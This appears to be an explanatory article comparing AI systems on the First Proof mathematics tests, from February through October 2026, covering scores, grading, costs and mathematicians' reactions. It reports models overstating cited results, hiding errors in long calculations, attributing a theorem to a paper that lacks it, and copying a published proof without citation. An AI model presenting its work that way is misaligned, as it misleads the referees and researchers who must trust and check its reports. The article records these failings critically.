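| Deep Think, Problem 10 only | Public | Two researchers sampled the answers and chose which to join | Several | No votes reported |
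| Armstrong and colleagues | Several models | Many rounds of prompting | Many | The authors, with an audit under way |

In the next table, "likely correct" is OpenAI's own assessment as of 20 February, and the Aletheia column gives the verdict on the team's preferred answer.

| Problem | Organisers' trials | OpenAI's model | Aletheia | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, shifted random fields | Failed | Not claimed | No solution | Not claimed |
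| 2, matrix groups | Failed | Claimed, then withdrawn | Correct | Not claimed |
| 3, random processes | Solved an easier problem | Not claimed | No solution | Claimed |
| 4, polynomials with real roots | Failed | Likely correct | No solution | Not claimed |
| 5, algebraic topology | Right criterion, incomplete proof | Likely correct | Correct | Not claimed |
| 6, graphs | Failed | Likely correct | No solution | Not claimed |
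| 7, lattices and manifolds | Failed | Not claimed | Correct | Not claimed |
| 8, smoothing surfaces | Right start, faulty joining | Not claimed | Correct according to five of seven experts | Not claimed |
| 9, tensors | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Not claimed |
| 10, numerical algorithm | Correct | Likely correct | Correct | Claimed |

Aletheia and OpenAI's model both solved Problems 5, 9 and 10. Aletheia alone solved 2, 7 and 8, and OpenAI's model alone solved 4 and 6. Together they solved eight problems, or seven without Aletheia's disputed proof for Problem 8.

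Only Problems 1 and 3 remain. A sketch of the proof for Problem 1 was already on Martin Hairer's homepage, but its availability was not enough to get the problem solved. If Armstrong and colleagues' answer to Problem 3 passes its audit, the total will rise to nine.

Aletheia returned no solution to Problems 4 and 6, but another AI system apparently solved both in the same week. An abstention from Aletheia therefore means that this agent failed within its limits, not that the problem is beyond current AI.

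### Why six against five is not a ranking

The later Scientific American article wrongly reported that Google, like OpenAI, had answered all ten problems. This error makes the two companies' scores look directly comparable, as if Google had given six right answers and four wrong ones, and OpenAI five of each.

Aletheia's preferred answers were right on every problem it attempted, if Problem 8 counts as correct. OpenAI posted ten proofs but vouched for only six, and withdrew one of those. Aletheia therefore has the better record on reliability, though partly because people chose between its two agents' answers.

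The difference in the number of problems solved means much less. The two systems had different results on only five problems, of which Aletheia solved three and the other system two, the most even split possible. If the two dissenters on Problem 8 are right, each system solved five. Neither of Aletheia's agents solved more than five on its own.

Each system had some advantages in how it was tested. OpenAI's model had more human help and an unknown number of tries, but it was still being trained during the test. Aletheia's procedure was cleaner, but it was allowed fewer attempts. The verdicts are also hard to compare, because DeepMind published a vote count for each problem, while OpenAI published only its belief, after expert feedback, that the proofs had a high chance of being correct. A fair ranking would need the same judges to grade both sets of proofs under one standard, and many more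 than ten problems.

### The gap between company systems and public ones

Scientific American reported that the two companies had solved eight problems between them, compared with three solved with public models. The three are the organisers' two plus one more from all the amateurs and professionals who built networks of public models during the week. The magazine does not name the extra problem, but a company had probably solved it too, because the article gives eight as the total for all AI systems.

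The article gives three possible explanations for the gap: the companies had better unreleased models, they had better software around those models, or human mathematicians helped more than the companies disclosed.

OpenAI's unreleased model clearly explains part of its result, and human help may explain some of it too. For Aletheia, the software seems more important. Agent A used the same base model as the February version of Deep Think, but it solved Problems 2 and 5, which the public Deep Think did not solve when the organisers queried it once on each problem. The organisers may have tested a slightly older version, and Agent A used far more computation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's loop. But it suggests that an unreleased model isn't needed to explain Agent A's four solutions. Agent B used a different base model, so this argument doesn't cover Problems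 7 and 8.

### How mathematicians and the companies reacted

The earliest reactions were lukewarm. In the first Scientific American article, which does not mention DeepMind, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. Kevin Barreto, who had worked on the Erdős study with DeepMind, was "somewhat disappointed". But Scott Armstrong had heard from colleagues who were in shock, and said AI tools were already changing mathematics.

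Abouzaid said in the same article that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". That description fits Aletheia's proof for Problem 9, which needs only linear algebra, but not Agent B's proof for Problem 7, which relies on a 1988 theorem about the Novikov conjecture. Abouzaid was also surprised by how much labour the AI companies had put into the test. Williams was more concerned about human contributions to the answers, and asked how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI".

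Comments in the later article were more favourable. Williams said the organisers were "quite impressed" and that the problems were at the edge of what AI models could solve, perhaps together with experts. She had not expected each company's system to solve several problems that the other could not. Litt said the performance was better than he had expected. This is consistent with the earlier comments, because his first prediction was about public models and was accurate.

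Litt also complained that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their eight solutions. According to the article, some answers overstate published results they cite, or contain a crucial mistake hidden in a long calculation. Litt called the models "not very honest". Abouzaid said the first round showed how difficult checking can be, because the models make mistakes that no human who knew the terminology would make. A referee's instincts about where a proof is likely to fail are less useful on such a text. DeepMind's team likewise describes reliability as the "primary bottleneck" to wider use of AI in research mathematics.

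Kolda is more sceptical about what the systems are doing. She thinks an AI system's chance of solving a problem depends on how common the general approach is in the literature, even if the pieces are scattered and in different terminology. She cites her own problem, where the models used a published technique without naming the source. She calls the inability to cite sources reliably "a killer". As vice president for publications at SIAM, a society for applied mathematics, she already handles cases of authors who publish AI output without checking it. She still expects AI to change mathematical research permanently, with mathematicians deciding which questions are worth asking.

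Her account fits Problems 5 and 10 well, where the AI solutions stay close to published work. For Problem 7, Aletheia had to combine known theorems into an argument for a case that was still open in the literature, so her account fits less well.

OpenAI took the results as support for this kind of test, and called novel research perhaps the most important way to evaluate the next generation of models. It also suggested that an academic department with enough expertise in the right areas could conceivably solve many of the ten problems in a week. Nobody tried this, so there is no human score to compare with five or six. OpenAI said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous evaluation with the organisers. They wanted one too, and Abouzaid insisted that next time his team would run any non-public model itself, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing".

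## The controlled First Proof tests of June and October 2026

For the second batch of problems, the organisers ran every AI system themselves. Abouzaid and Srivastava published the results on 10 June 2026, and a third batch followed in October. Aletheia took part in neither. Entrants had to use publicly available models and let the organisers publish their code. Aletheia was an internal agent, so DeepMind would have had to release Aletheia's software to enter it.

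Abouzaid had wanted his team to run any non-public models itself, but the organisers excluded such models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems they could in principle use. OpenAI therefore could not enter a model like the unreleased one that had probably solved five of the February problems, and entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro instead.

### What the organisers changed

In February nobody outside a company could tell how many attempts its system had made or what its staff had typed while it worked. In June the organisers loaded each harness onto a fresh cloud machine, gave it all ten problems and collected its answers within 24 hours. The systems could go online to call their models and fetch papers, but nobody could prompt them again. Each system returned one answer per problem, so nobody could choose between two answers the way DeepMind's team had.

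Leaks were another weakness of the first batch, since Google and OpenAI had kept some of the questions from the organisers' trials. This time the contributing mathematicians could test their problems only through a service where the model companies retained no data. None of the models they tried solved any of the ten problems in the final set. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so nobody tested the problems on it in advance.

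The trials also helped to find older work close to the answers. For several February problems, such work had turned up only after the test. Two candidate problems were dropped after a model immediately reduced one to a published result and found a reference that quickly gave the answer to the other.

The biggest change was in the grading. In February the organisers had graded nothing, and DeepMind had picked its own experts. Thirty specialists refereed the June answers, which carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. Two or three referees read each answer, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

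Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them that a revision was minor if a specialist could make the fix so reliably that nobody would need to review it. They also said that a comprehensible and correct proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

Nature called this the first test of its kind to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

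The organisers were less financially independent than before. They had taken no funding for the first batch, but now they had unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and expected money from Google's charitable arm. They spent the companies' money on creating the problems and assessing the solutions, and paid none of it to the editors. The blind refereeing and published reports would make it hard to favour a donor.

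### The June results

Three of the four systems were university harnesses. ProofCouncil came from a team mostly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that OpenAI entered on its own as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Subject of the June problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
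|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| Möbius bands | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| Weighted random sums | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Maps between boxes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A heat equation with noise | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Lattices built from trees | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
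| Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor revisions | Flawless | Minor revisions |
| Matroids | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
| Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |
| **Passed** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

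The best score was therefore six. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reported it as "six or seven" because ProofCouncil returned nothing on the lattice problem after errors from OpenAI's servers lasted longer than the harness allowed. Abouzaid and Srivastava find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have solved the problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it and did no better than ProofCouncil on any of the others. That is a fair guess, but there is no proof to grade. Seven is also the number of problems that at least one of the four systems solved.

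The harnesses' extra computation added little to their scores. ProofCouncil spent 27 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed one more problem. About three fifths of its spending went on three problems it failed. The UCLA harness spent even more and passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Momus's developers found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls, so its low score is weak evidence about Gemini.

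#### A problem that every system failed

Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem about how large one four-dimensional box, $R$, must be for a certain kind of map onto another, $S$, to exist. The map must send the boundary of $R$ to the boundary of $S$ and cover $S$ once, counted with signs. It may stretch lengths in some directions if it shrinks them in others, but it must never increase the area of a surface.

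A map that never increases areas cannot increase four-dimensional volumes either, so $R$ needs at least the volume of $S$. Guth asked for a proof of something stronger in the case where the shortest side of $R$ is much shorter than that of $S$. Let the sides of each box be in increasing order. Then, for some fixed constant $k>0$, either $R_3R_4 > kS_3S_4$, or

$$R_1R_2R_3R_4 > k\,S_1S_2^{1/2}S_3^{3/2}S_4.$$

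The right-hand side, apart from $k$, is the volume of $S$ times $\sqrt{S_3/S_2}$. If $S$ has sides 1, 1, 100 and 100, the square root is 10.

Mathematicians had already solved an easier version, in which the map need only be defined on part of $R$. Guth's main new idea is a way to distinguish the two versions. He removes a rectangle from $S$, removes from $R$ everything the map sends to that rectangle, and studies the topology of what remains. He found the proof as a postdoc, spending about a third of his working time on it for about two weeks, and never published it.

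ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the literature, then reduced the rest of the problem to a complicated inequality, which it said it could not prove. One referee wrote that the answer had some of Guth's ideas "but not the most novel idea in the solution". The attempt cost $951, more than ProofCouncil spent on any other problem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem. Momus began with two false inequalities. Doubling every side of both boxes refutes them, because one side of each inequality grows by a factor of 16 and the other by 32.

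ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer was the most misleading. It deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and it attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by Guth that does not contain it.

Abouzaid and Srivastava observe that the systems did best on problems resembling results already in the literature. Guth's problem fits this pattern, but the noisy heat equation problem does not. Its three contributors asked whether a heat equation with random noise, plus a sharp push wherever the solution is zero, can have more than one equilibrium distribution. The push is too irregular for the classical methods, and the proof took them four to five weeks.

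ProofCouncil proved for $313 that there is at most one, using an approach the referees considered new. It showed that, at any positive time, every event with probability zero under a certain Gaussian distribution also has probability zero for the solution. This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the one in the human proof, which concerns long-run behaviour.

### Missing sources and the labour of checking

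Referees flagged problems with the references in six of ProofCouncil's nine answers. In four of its six passing answers, ProofCouncil left out work that it should have cited.

The worst case was the problem on Möbius bands. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than $\sqrt3$ times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he set a version in which the band consists of flat triangles and the map may distort them. Three systems solved it, all by translating his published argument. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line without citing it, and even used the same labels for points. The UCLA harness cited two much older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that it was "pretty shocking that mine is not" cited.

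Abouzaid and Srivastava say that a human who submitted such a solution would be accused of plagiarism. All three answers still passed because the mathematics was right. A pass in June therefore meant that a proof was correct or easy to correct, though a journal might well have rejected it.

The other main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions", as Abouzaid put it in an article by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The systems produced 39 answers, and each needed at least two referees, for a total of at least 78 readings by specialists. Most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting at Harvard.

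The answers were laborious to read because they tended to treat routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hard ones. On the matroid problem, ProofCouncil presented a key claim as a known fact, with one citation that covers only a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim and think it is probably true but would take substantial work to prove. On the heat equation problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error.

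ProofCouncil's answer on von Neumann algebras had a sound strategy, but one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. Odd wording also slowed the referees down. One called the phrase "structurally mandates" in an answer from Momus "especially egregious". Aletheia's proof for Problem 9 uses a similar phrase, "strictly mandates".

### The October test

The third batch kept the 24-hour limit and the rule against further prompting. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised the page limit for human proofs to 12, from eight in June and about five in February. The organisers ran the systems between 2 and 5 October, and thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October.

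The reviewers graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately in October. In June they had given a single overall grade, so "minor revisions" could mean either a small mathematical gap or a missing bibliography.

Wrong answers could now score below zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, an unsubmitted problem scored zero, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. If a right answer earns a full point and a wrong one loses a full point, a system should submit only when it estimates that its answer is more likely right than wrong. In practice, scores were averaged over several reviewers and could fall between −1 and 1.

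| System | Developer | Base models | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent entrant | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. Its low total is therefore partly due to caution. A mathematician who had to check every submission might prefer Siege to MerLean, which solved only one more problem.

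First Proof (2026) reported that running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36, while running ProofCouncil cost $1,888. ProofCouncil solved two more problems, at an additional cost of more than $900 each. The organisers worry that access to computing power could become a barrier in basic research. A harness can also lower performance. MerLean could call GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

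Citations had improved but were still patchy. Reviewers found them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition.

Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. All its answers had major errors, and producing them cost about $2,000 in total. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the models the organisers had tried on the February problems. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months that Epoch AI, a research group, had measured on general benchmarks. But with only one such entrant, it is hard to tell how much of the weakness came from the model and how much from the harness. The organisers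 plan to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

First Proof also says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. This implies a June score of seven for ProofCouncil, which seems to include the lattice problem it never answered. The problems, the scoring and the base models all changed between the two batches, so the results do not measure progress on a fixed scale.

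### How far the tests bear on Aletheia's score

ProofCouncil solved six problems in June, the same number DeepMind reported for Aletheia in February, with only one answer per problem and no say in who graded it. This shows that an agent built around a strong language model can solve about six such problems without human help, which makes DeepMind's figure easier to believe but doesn't verify any of Aletheia's proofs.

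The equal scores also don't mean that the systems were equally good. ProofCouncil had newer models, and its main one solved five of the June problems by itself, whereas the public models in the organisers' February trials had solved two. But the human proofs in June could be longer, and the organisers had kept only problems that several public models had failed to solve beforehand. *From Solvers to Research* argues for evaluating a particular version of a whole workflow, including its model, tools, computation and human interventions. By that standard, the February and June scores are for different workflows.

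Ten is also a very small number of problems. If they were a random sample of such questions, a score of six would be compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%.

The controlled tests raise a question about how much Aletheia's harness contributed. In June and October, the best harness solved one or two more problems than OpenAI's model did alone, while other harnesses solved the same number or fewer. Aletheia solved four more than the public chatbots had in February. Its loop may have been better, but its second answers, its graders' standard and its extra computation may also have helped. Only running Aletheia and its base model under the same rules could separate these effects.

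Aletheia's disputed proof for Problem 8 would probably have fared worse under the June grading rule. A referee who wanted the joining step written out and checked would have had to ask for major revisions, which counted as a failure. The October scoring would have suited Aletheia better because its four abstentions would not have been penalized.

### Aletheia's successor

DeepMind continued to work on mathematics outside First Proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri 2026) reports that its Lean-based agent, AlphaProof Nexus, solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each. In December 2025, Aletheia had found new solutions to four of 700 Erdős problems, but the two sets of problems differed.

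Aletheia2, a Google multi-agent system, appeared in early December 2026. It worked with Cogentic, another of Google's multi-agent systems, on a 1984 number theory conjecture, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Both ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind.

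The conjecture is about number systems in which factorisation into primes is not unique. If one adds $\sqrt{-5}$ to the whole numbers, for example, 6 equals both $2\times3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. A finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of elements whose fifth power is the identity averages exactly 2 over the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding statement for third powers in 1971.

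A new 191-page paper proves the prediction for fifth powers, and a 70-page companion addresses related questions. Cogentic wrote the main theorems of both in Lean. It is unclear how much of the argument came from Aletheia2. 新智元 credits both systems, while *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the arguments to Cogentic.

By then AI systems were settling much more famous questions than the First Proof lemmas. In early October OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems its model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had also been settled. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists a Lean proof by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's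 model Claude.
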